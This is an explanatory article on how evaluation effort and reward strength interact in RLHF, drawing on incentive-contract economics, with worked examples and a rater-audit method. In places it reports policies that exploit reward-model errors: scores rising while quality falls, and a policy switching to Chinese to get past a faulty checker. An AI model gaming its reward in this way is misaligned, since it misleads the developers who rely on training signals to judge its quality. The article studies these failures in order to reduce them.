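# Evaluation effort and reward strength in training AI with human feedback

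## How reward training works, and the two quantities to be set

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits tasks for which nobody can write a rule that separates good outputs from bad ones, such as summarizing an article. People judge a sample of the outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training then pushes the first model toward outputs that the second rates highly. Whoever runs the training must decide how much effort to put into judging outputs and how strongly to push the model toward high ratings. The two decisions are linked because a strong push toward inaccurate ratings leads the model to produce outputs that are overrated as well as outputs that are better.

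### From comparisons to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual procedure into three phases. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the task to produce the reference policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over the possible answers to each prompt. Next, the developers sample pairs of answers from the reference policy, ask human raters which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to the raters' choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the score. In the last phase, a copy of the reference policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the copy so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

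The raters compare answers instead of grading them because grades are unreliable. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people struggled to grade answers consistently on a fine-grained absolute scale.

Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, under which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

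$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual verdicts as probable as possible under this formula. In practice, they minimize a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each verdict. If the preferred answer already scores 1 point higher, the loss on that comparison is 0.31; if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert derives this loss and points out that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so only the gaps between scores for answers to the same prompt are meaningful.

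*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early large demonstration at OpenAI, which trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human-written summaries.

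### Evaluation effort

Evaluation effort is everything a developer spends on judging outputs. The same money can buy quite different things:

- More comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues got good results with 5,000 for continuing a text in a given style, and collected 60,000 for summarization.
- More ratings of each comparison, so that a majority can outvote a slip. Stiennon and colleagues usually bought only one, in order to cover more pairs.
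- More answers per prompt. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four at a time, which spreads the cost of reading the prompt. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters ranked between four and nine.
- Skill and time. Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour, trained them on examples with immediate feedback, and had them write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post.
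- Fresh comparisons of what the partly trained policy now produces. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during some runs for this reason.
- Computation for automated judges, which are language models that apply a written rubric in place of a person.

Buyers of human preference data spend some of their money learning how to ask for it. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert puts a typical contract at about 500,000 dollars and says that buyers throw out much of the first batches while they are still narrowing down their goals and methods.

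### Reward strength

Reward strength is how far training moves the policy toward high-scoring outputs. Developers limit it because the score is only a proxy for quality, and Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, describes how too strong a push makes the model worse while its score still rises. The standard limit is a penalty on distance from the reference policy. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

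where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ a positive number that the developer chooses. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

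The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become, averaged over the answers that the trained policy produces. It is measured in nats. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of 0, and at 1 nat a typical answer has become about 2.7 times as probable as it was. Stiennon and colleagues add the penalty because it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

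The policy that maximizes this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. This is often called an exponential tilt. Physicists knew the form long before language models existed, as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work from 2005 and 2007, which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

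Suppose that a prompt has just two possible answers. Answer A is direct and correct, and the reference policy gives it a probability of 20%. Answer B is vague and has the other 80%. The reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. With $\beta = 1$, A's weight becomes 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and B's stays at 0.8, so that A's new probability is 0.54 / 1.34, or 40%. Smaller values of $\beta$ push harder:

| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds of A against B | Probability of A | KL divergence (nats) |
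|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 93% | 1.27 |

If the scores double to 2 and 0 and $\beta$ stays at 1, the odds are multiplied by $e^{2/1}$, the same factor that a score of 1 gives with $\beta = 0.5$, and A again ends at 65%. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$ because scores enter the formula only after division by $\beta$. We can therefore tell little about the strength of the reward from $\beta$ without knowing the scale of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's outputs.

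Even with the scale fixed, $\beta$ controls the policy's distance from the reference only indirectly, because the formula describes perfect optimization and real runs stop short of it. Stiennon and colleagues did three runs from the same starting model with the same reward model. The policy finished 3.8 nats from the reference with $\beta$ at 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07, and 19.0 at 0.05, so halving $\beta$ multiplied the distance by five. Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances. For some experiments they set a target KL divergence and used a controller that adjusted $\beta$ to hit it. A developer can also set a KL budget, the largest divergence allowed, and stop training when it is reached. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most modern implementations keep $\beta$ fixed,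 which makes it more important to measure the resulting divergence.

Some choices change the reward strength without changing $\beta$. Periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one, for example, lets the policy drift further each time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that solving the problem $k$ times with such resets leads to the same optimum as solving it once with $\beta / k$. Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but $\beta$ has the same meaning in its formula.

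The simplest way to apply a reward model involves no further training at all. In best-of-N, the reference policy generates N candidate answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N means a stronger push. The usual figure for the resulting KL divergence is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which comes to 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound, although earlier papers had used it as an exact value. It is accurate when the same answer rarely turns up twice among the candidates, as with long texts. It fails when there are few possible answers, and the two-answer example shows by how much:

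| N | Formula (nats) | Chance that A is among the candidates | Actual KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 59% | 0.36 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 97% | 1.44 |
| 64 | 3.17 | nearly 100% | 1.61 |

Once the policy always gives answer A it has nowhere further to go, and the divergence stops at log 5, or 1.61.

Because the formula grows with the logarithm of N, best-of-N stays close to the reference policy at any practical number of candidates. The larger of Stiennon and colleagues' two final policies ended 14 nats from its reference, and best-of-N would need more than three million candidates per prompt to reach that divergence. But Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-N won more comparisons than reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence.

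### Algorithms that rescale rewards

Doubling the scores is equivalent to halving $\beta$ when the algorithm uses the scores unchanged, but many current algorithms adjust them first. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common for language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each answer. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers, which receive advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether their scores are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Multiplying all the scores by two, or by a hundred, does not change the advantages.

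With an algorithm that rescales rewards, the strength depends on other settings. The KL penalty still matters, because GRPO adds it outside the rescaled part, and so does the number of training steps. If the reward is a sum of terms, such as correctness plus a bonus for brevity, their relative weights also matter, because rescaling the sum doesn't change their proportions.

Weights are a less dependable control than they look. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward term is much easier to earn than another, the model often pursues the easy one whatever the weights. Giving the easy reward only after the answer had met a threshold on the hard one worked better. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a more extreme failure in language-model agents that received a small extra reward for prediction. When every attempt in a group failed the task, the main reward was the same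 for all of them, so the small term supplied most of the variation and the division scaled it up to full size. Changing the term's coefficient over a tenfold range did not consistently change the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes reward strength depend on how accurately the answers are scored. If all the answers in a group are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is error, and the division enlarges that error to the size of a real difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved the quality and variety of outputs when a learned reward model produced the scores, and made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

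Some algorithms preserve the scale of the scores. Liu and colleagues mention Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2, which subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so larger scores again produce a stronger training signal. *REINFORCE++* (2025) subtracts the KL penalty from the score, then rescales the total across a whole batch. Doubling both the score and the penalty therefore has no effect, but doubling only the score still gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty. A developer has to know which method another team's run used before interpreting its reward scale or $\beta$.

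### Noise, shared error and distortion

Evaluations go wrong in ways that respond differently to money.

Noise is error that differs from rating to rating and shrinks when ratings are averaged. For example, a tired rater may click the wrong button, or two summaries may be so close in quality that the choice is nearly random. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, raters agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. Taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

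Shared error is error that many raters make in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. The summarization models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and raters preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick test of accuracy, since a copied sentence cannot misstate the article. If most raters take that shortcut, adding more raters from the same pool repeats the mistake and makes the result look more certain. Different raters, more time or better instructions might correct the error.

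Distortion is a mismatch between what raises the score and what serves the goal. It remains even when the score has no noise. ROUGE, a traditional measure of summary quality, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. The calculation is exact and repeatable, but a summary can share many words with the reference and still get the main fact wrong. Stiennon and colleagues found that people judged summaries optimized for ROUGE to be worse than summaries optimized for the learned reward model. Fixing this requires a different measure, because counting words more carefully would not help.

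In practice the kinds mix, and a single agreement rate does not reveal the proportions; separating them takes tests designed for the purpose.

### A team with 60,000 dollars

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a small team is training a model to answer the public's questions about tax forms and has 60,000 dollars for evaluation. A comparison by a crowd worker costs 1 dollar and matches the verdict of a careful expert panel 75% of the time. A comparison by a single expert costs 12 dollars and matches the panel 95% of the time. The team uses the panel's verdicts as a stand-in for the quality it wants, but the panel is too slow and expensive to label training data in bulk.

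The whole budget buys 60,000 crowd comparisons, 5,000 expert ones, or some mixture. The crowd's 25% of mismatches could be noise, which would largely average out over more comparisons, or a misunderstanding of the tax rules that most crowd workers share. The 75% figure is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Neither percentage can reveal distortion, because if the panel rewards answers that sound thorough but the public needs answers it can act on, raters who match the panel perfectly will pass the panel's preference on to the model.

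The choice of raters also changes the reward strength, even if $\beta$ stays the same. Suppose crowd raters prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time, experts prefer it 95% of the time, and the reward model reproduces these preferences exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap between the answers is 1.10 for the crowd and 2.94 for the experts. With $\beta = 1$, training on the crowd's comparisons multiplies the odds of A by 3, and training on the experts' comparisons multiplies them by 19. If A began at 20%, it ends at 43% with the crowd and 83% with the experts. A team that switches from crowd to experts and keeps its old $\beta$ gets better measurements but also, without deciding to, makes the reward more than two and a half times as strong. Rescaling the reward model to a fixed variance, as Ziegler and colleagues did, would remove most of this automatic adjustment and leave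 the team to set the strength itself.

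## The economic rule for measuring better or rewarding more

Employers also have to decide how carefully to measure work and how much pay should depend on the result. Economists have studied these decisions since the 1970s, and their basic model has one employer, one worker and one task. In that model, the employer should measure performance more precisely when more pay depends on it, and should make more pay depend on it when the measurement is more precise. This rule doesn't automatically apply to training AI systems, because its derivation relies on workers' dislike of risk, which an AI system in training does not share.

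### Why noise weakens incentives

Suppose that a salesperson chooses a level of effort $e$. The employer cannot observe the effort, only a measure of performance that equals effort plus noise. The noise has a mean of zero and a variance of $V$. Pay consists of a fixed amount $a$ and a rate $b$ for each unit of measured performance:

$$\text{pay} = a + b\,(e + \text{noise})$$

The rate $b$ is the strength of the incentive. Each unit of effort is worth $p$ to the employer. Effort $e$ costs the worker $c e^2/2$, so each additional unit costs more than the one before.

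Noise makes pay uncertain, and most workers would accept a little less money on average to avoid the uncertainty. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) puts the cost of this risk at $r b^2 V/2$ for normally distributed noise and a standard form of risk aversion. Here $r$ is the worker's degree of risk aversion, not a reward model's score. The rate $b$ is squared because the variance of pay is $b^2 V$, so doubling $b$ quadruples the cost.

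The worker adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns. The next unit costs $ce$ and earns $b$, so the worker chooses $e = b/c$. The employer then sets the fixed amount $a$ just high enough to make up for the effort and the risk, and keeps the rest of the value. The best rate for the employer is therefore the one that maximizes the total:

$$pe - \frac{c e^2}{2} - \frac{r b^2 V}{2} \;=\; \frac{pb}{c} - \frac{b^2}{2c} - \frac{r b^2 V}{2}$$

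Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $p/c - b/c - rbV = 0$, and so

$$b = \frac{p}{1 + rcV}$$

When $p$, $r$ and $c$ all equal 1, a perfect measure gives $b = 1$, so the worker receives the full value of each additional unit of effort. A noise variance of 0.25 lowers $b$ to 0.8, and a variance of 1 lowers it to 0.5.

In a 1992 textbook, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called this the incentive intensity principle. Lecture slides from the University of Michigan list four factors, shown here with their symbols in the formula: the profit from additional effort ($p$), the precision of the measurement ($V$), the worker's tolerance for risk ($r$) and the worker's responsiveness to incentives ($c$). When $c$ is small, a slightly higher rate produces much more effort, which justifies a higher rate.

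A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target may hold back sales once the target is safe, to get a head start on the next month. A straight-line, or linear, contract removes this incentive because every sale earns the same amount. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that a linear contract is the best possible contract in a model where the worker can adjust effort as results come in.

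Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. The economist Canice Prendergast has pointed out that several empirical studies contradict the prediction that noisier work carries weaker incentives. Studies of monitoring costs in retail contracts had conflicting findings, and Lafontaine and Slade built a model to reconcile them in *Retail Contracting and Costly Monitoring* (1996).

### Buying precision

An employer can usually reduce the noise by spending more on measurement. Let $M(V)$ be the cost of getting the variance down to $V$. At the best level of spending, the last dollar spent on measurement saves exactly one dollar in the cost of risk. A small reduction in $V$ saves $r b^2/2$ per unit and costs $-M'(V)$ per unit, so

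$$\frac{r b^2}{2} = -M'(V)$$

The minus sign is there because $M$ falls as $V$ rises. This is Milgrom and Roberts's monitoring intensity principle. A higher $b$ makes each reduction in noise more valuable, and each reduction in noise raises the best $b$, so an employer has to choose the two together.

Suppose $r = c = 1$ and $M = 0.02/V$. Costs take this form when the employer averages independent ratings, because halving the variance requires twice as many ratings. The monitoring rule becomes $b^2/2 = 0.02/V^2$, or $bV = 0.2$. The incentive rule becomes $b + bV = p$. Together they give $b = p - 0.2$ and $V = 0.2/b$.

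| Value of a unit of effort, $p$ | Incentive, $b$ | Noise variance, $V$ | Spending on measurement | Total value after that spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 1.62 |

When effort becomes twice as valuable, the employer more than doubles the incentive and cuts the variance by more than half. If the employer changed neither, the total value would be 1.12. Raising only the incentive, to 1.6, would increase it to 1.52. Improving only the measurement would add nothing, because at $b = 0.8$ the best variance is still 0.25. In this model, precision helps only by making pay less risky, and that risk depends on $b$, not on the value of effort. If a unit of effort is worth 0.2 or less, the employer should pay a flat wage and measure nothing.

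When measurement becomes cheaper, an employer can measure more precisely and still spend less. If the cost falls to a quarter, so that $M = 0.005/V$, the best settings for $p = 1$ are $b = 0.9$ and $V = 0.11$. The employer measures more than twice as precisely and spends 0.045 instead of 0.08. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) presents a related model in which the employer pays to sort performance data into ratings. Cheaper data processing leads to finer ratings, while rising costs lead firms to evaluate groups instead of individuals.

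A poor measure can still be worth using beside a good one. Holmström shows that when the contract can take any form, an additional signal has value whenever it carries information about the worker's effort that the first signal lacks. This holds even for a very noisy signal, though it gets little weight in the contract.

### Limits on penalties

For a worker who does not mind risk, $r$ is zero, and the formulas give $b = p$ and no spending on precision. As Holmström describes, the employer can in effect rent out the job. The worker pays a fixed fee and keeps everything the work produces, and the noise averages out.

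Few workers could pay such a fee, and an employer can rarely take money from someone after a bad result. This restriction, which economists call limited liability, gives employers a different reason to measure well. In an invented example, a risk-neutral worker can do a job at a personal cost of 1 or shirk, and the employer's check reaches the right verdict 75% of the time. Working raises the chance of a good verdict from 25% to 75%, so to make working worthwhile, pay after a good verdict must exceed pay after a bad one by at least 1/0.5, or 2. If pay cannot go below zero, the least the employer can offer is 2 after a good verdict and 0 after a bad one. Average pay is then 1.5, which is 50% more than the work costs the worker.

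With a check that is right 95% of the time, the employer needs a gap of only 1/0.9, or 1.11, and average pay falls to 1.06. The employer would therefore pay up to 0.44 for the better check and, after buying it, use a weaker incentive. But if the employer can also fine the worker 0.5 for a bad verdict, the cheap check with a payment of 1.5 for a good verdict keeps the gap at 2 and brings average pay to exactly 1. The better check then saves nothing, because no worker would take the job for less than the 1 it costs them.

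Demougin and Fluet (2001), in *Monitoring versus incentives*, derive general results of this kind for risk-neutral employers and workers. The employer uses less monitoring and stronger incentives when the worker can bear larger penalties or when monitoring becomes more expensive. To get more effort, the employer may increase monitoring, incentives or both. In some cases the cheapest way to get it is to weaken incentives and monitor much more precisely, the reverse of the pattern in the table. Their earlier working paper, *Monitoring, Moral Hazard and Limited Liability* (1995), shows that an employer who chooses how much to monitor always sets the largest permitted penalty.

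Large rewards can also replace precision. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) study an employer who buys signals about a worker's effort at a constant price. If the worker is not too averse to risk, the employer can get as close as desired to the result of observing effort directly by paying a very large bonus very rarely.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *Does improved information improve incentives?*, found that better measurement can reduce effort. In their model, the best contract pays nothing until output passes a target, and then pays the worker every dollar above it. In one of their examples, the noise is uniformly distributed. If it lies between −2 and 2 and effort costs $e^2/2$, their formulas put the employer's best target at 1.25, and the worker chooses an effort of 0.25. If the noise is then halved and the target stays the same, effort drops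 to zero. Some effort was worthwhile before because a lucky draw could carry the worker past the target, but with less noise, passing it takes more effort than the pay justifies.

The employer can fix this by lowering the target to 0.5, which raises effort to 0.5, twice its original level. Chaigneau and colleagues show that better information never lowers profit once the employer has adjusted the contract, since an employer who preferred noise could add some. When the target is easy, more precise measurement increases effort even without changing the contract, because bad luck is less likely to wipe out the reward. The same pattern appears with workers who dislike risk, so the cause is the floor on pay.

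### The missing aversion to risk

Several researchers have described AI training in terms of employment. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) treats the reward function as part of a contract between a designer and a language model. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies economic results showing that workers with several tasks neglect the ones their employer measures badly.

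The one-task rule does not transfer so directly. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average score. If every score contains fresh noise with a mean of zero, the noise drops out of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{score} + \text{noise}\,] = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{score}\,]$$

For a given $\beta$, the best policy is therefore the same with the noise as without it. A policy under gradient training has no aversion to risk, so the developer does not have to compensate it for uncertain rewards as an employer would compensate a worker for uncertain pay. The limited liability argument also fails, because the developer can widen the gap between good and bad scores without paying more, and can set scores as far below zero as they like.

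Even when $r = 0$, noise harms training in two other ways, so it would be a mistake to follow the formulas literally and use strong rewards while spending nothing on accuracy.

### Noisy gradients

At each step, training uses a sample of scored answers to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy. Noisy scores make this estimate vary more from sample to sample, so the policy changes more erratically and needs more samples to make the same progress. In an algorithm that uses the scores unchanged, multiplying them all by $b$ multiplies the variance that noise adds to each step by $b^2$. The term $b^2 V$ therefore appears again, even without any aversion to risk. But the developer can shrink it by averaging over more answers or taking smaller steps, which mainly requires more computation.

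Noise in pass-or-fail verdicts also shrinks the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but reverses the verdict with probability $\eta$, the gap falls from 1 to $1 - 2\eta$. With 25% reversals it is 0.5, and the developer has to halve $\beta$ to push as hard as before. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, estimate the reversal rates and correct the rewards so that the gradient is right on average. They report gains of up to 6.7 percentage points on math tasks and 1.5 on programming. Their analysis also suggests that scoring answers in groups already reduces the effect of errors on individual answers.

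Wrong labels also disturb the earlier stage, when developers fit the reward model. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) calculates the effect for reward models that judge each step of a solution. If $q$ is the true probability of a positive label and each label flips with probability $\eta$, then the average squared size of the gradient at the correct solution is proportional to

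$$(1 - 4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta$$

For a clear-cut step with $q = 0.95$, this comes to 0.05 with no flipped labels, 0.09 with 5% flipped and 0.25 with 25% flipped. Getting a quarter of the labels wrong therefore makes the corrections five times as large by this measure, even though a model that has already found the right answer should have little left to correct.

### Noise that becomes permanent

The second channel is more serious because more computation during policy training does not help. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and its mistakes no longer change once the fitting ends. If it overrates one kind of answer by one point, the policy gets an extra point every time it produces one.

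Suppose that 100 answers are equally good and that each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 1. If each scoring has a new error, no answer stays ahead for long. If each answer instead keeps its first error, the highest-scoring answer stays about 2.5 points above the average, and a strong reward moves the policy towards it even though it is no better than the others.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes how reward models in RLHF tend to memorize wrong labels and how policy training then amplifies the errors. The paper estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, are noisy. Some of those labels may be for close comparisons on which careful raters would also disagree.

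A reward model averages out many of the random errors in human feedback if it fits a broad pattern across thousands of similar comparisons, but it preserves them if it memorizes individual judgments.

Researchers can study permanent errors in training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer against a known solution, by corrupting a chosen share of the solutions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct solutions with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the solutions wrong, accuracy stayed close to the uncorrupted result in most of seven combinations of model and subject. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on math and science. Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse at 50%. Llama fitted the wrong solutions nearly as fast as the right ones, which the paper interprets as a sign of memorization.

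*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from a harsher test, in which every solution was wrong. The wrong solutions again came from the model's own errors, so the model could easily reproduce them. Its accuracy declined even though its average reward was 149% higher than on clean data, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the run was going unusually well.

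The disagreement between these papers is smaller than their titles suggest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated checking, cites results in which wrong solutions of this type lowered accuracy by 1.5 points at a 10% error rate and by 9.8 points at 100%, averaged over five math benchmarks. A moderate share of these solutions does limited damage, and the damage grows steadily as the share rises.

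It also matters whether the policy can exploit an error to gain reward. *Checking the Checkers* describes a programming benchmark whose tests passed some bad programs. Training reward rose, but accuracy on new problems did not change, and the errors did not spread during 800 training steps. In another case, a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

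The review also reports that automated judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. These figures are not directly comparable with the 75% and 95% for the crowd and the experts in the tax-form example, because the judges' verdicts were used directly to train the policy, whereas a reward model would first pool the crowd's verdicts.

### What survives the move to AI

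The monitoring intensity principle still applies, but for a different reason. A strong reward pushes the policy further towards whatever the reward model overrates, so accuracy matters more when the reward is strong, and a more accurate reward model can support a stronger reward. A developer who plans to use only a weak reward gains little from expensive measurement, just as the employer in the example gained nothing from measuring better while leaving the rate unchanged.

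Demougin and Fluet's result applies only partly to AI training. Their employer monitors to save on pay, but a developer doesn't pay the model it trains. Still, a developer with a fixed quality target can often reach it with a weaker reward if the scores are more accurate. If the developer instead wants the best model the budget allows, better measurement usually justifies a stronger reward.

The finding of Chaigneau and colleagues has a plausible counterpart in pass-or-fail rewards, although the experiments above do not test it. If every answer in a group fails, the policy has nothing to learn from. An erratic checker that sometimes passes near misses, and passes better ones more often, still gives the policy some direction. A more precise checker with the same demanding standard removes that direction. The remedy would again be to lower the standard at first or choose easier problems.

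Responsiveness is a less reliable guide to how strong the reward should be. An employer should offer stronger incentives to a worker who responds readily to them. But a policy that responds readily to reward will also find the reward model's errors sooner, so responsiveness can be a reason for caution.

The formula $b = p/(1 + rcV)$ cannot be used to calculate reward strength, because a policy has no $r$ to estimate and the total variance of the ratings is the wrong value for $V$. A developer needs to know how much of the rating error will remain in the reward model after fitting, and whether the policy can exploit it.

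## Finding out what kind of error the evaluations contain

A team can use a sample of a few hundred pairs to separate the rating errors that more ratings would remove from those that more ratings would repeat. Each pair needs several crowd ratings and one careful verdict to compare them with. The team should make this comparison before buying ratings in bulk.

### The audit

For the tax-form team, whose figures are all invented, the audit could run as follows:

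1. Draw 200 training prompts at random and sample two answers to each from the current policy, because the reward model will have to judge answers like these.
2. Collect nine crowd ratings of each pair from different workers, showing the two answers in random order.
3. Get a verdict on each pair from the expert panel, without showing it the crowd's ratings. The panel also writes down its reason and how large the difference in quality is.
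4. Calculate how often a single rater matches the panel and how often two raters agree with each other. Then list the pairs on which nearly all raters contradicted the panel, and read them.

The crowd ratings cost 1,800 dollars, or 3% of the budget. The panel's time costs more and limits the sample size. Collecting two ratings per pair instead of nine would be cheaper, but it would measure the agreement rate to within about 6 percentage points either way rather than about 3.

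The panel makes mistakes too. If it misjudges a clear pair, nearly all the raters will disagree with it, so its mistake will look like an error shared by the crowd. A second group of experts should recheck the pairs on the list. The audit will not detect qualities that neither the crowd nor the panel notices.

### Where more ratings stop helping

Averaging $k$ ratings divides the variance of the noise by $k$ but leaves the shared error as it was:

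$$\text{error variance of the average} = \text{shared variance} + \frac{\text{noise variance}}{k}$$

Let $\rho$ be the shared variance as a fraction of a single rating's total error variance. It is also the correlation between two raters' errors. The formula then implies that $k$ ratings are worth

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, a number that never exceeds $1/\rho$.

Panels of automated judges reach this ceiling quickly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families classify 1,000 sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the right answer. The correlation between the judges' errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The first five provided 90% of that,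 and adding any number of similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6. By a rougher estimate, panels of human annotators did about twice as well.

More accurate judges can be less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three frontier models from different companies each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time on a standard test of preference judgments. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5 independent judges.

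### What agreement between raters reveals

In the tax-form case, a crowd rater matches the panel 75% of the time. If two raters make their errors independently, both are right on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. They agree in both cases, for a total of 62.5% of pairs.

Suppose the audit finds 70% agreement instead, with accuracy still at 75%. The raters then disagree on 30% of pairs, and the first rater is wrong on half of those, or 15% of all pairs. The first rater is wrong on 25% of pairs altogether, so both are wrong on the remaining 10%.

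These figures give the terms of the variance formula. If a wrong verdict counts as 1 and a right one as 0, a single verdict has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The shared part of that variance is the rate of joint errors minus the rate expected if errors were independent, 0.10 − 0.0625 = 0.0375. The noise is the remaining 0.15. The correlation is 0.0375 / 0.1875, or 0.2.

| Ratings per pair | Error variance of the average | Equivalent independent ratings |
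|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.088 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.068 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 0.054 | 3.5 |
| 25 | 0.044 | 4.3 |
| No limit | 0.038 | 5 |

Three ratings remove more than half of the variance. Going from nine ratings to 25 costs another 16 dollars per pair and removes only a fifth of the remaining variance.

The 70% agreement does not establish that the crowd misunderstands the tax rules, because hard pairs alone can produce it. If raters guess on 37.5% of the pairs and are wrong 10% of the time on the others, their overall accuracy is 75% and their agreement is 70%. Their errors are independent within each group of pairs, but two raters are much more likely to both be wrong on a hard pair than on an easy one. A shared misunderstanding could produce the same figures if every rater is wrong on 6.25% of pairs and each makes independent errors on 20% of the rest.

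| | Independent errors | Hard pairs | Shared misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater matches the panel | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Two raters agree | 62.5% | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of nine matches the panel | 95% | 81% | 92% |
| At least eight of nine contradict the panel | 0.01% | 0.7% | 6.3% |

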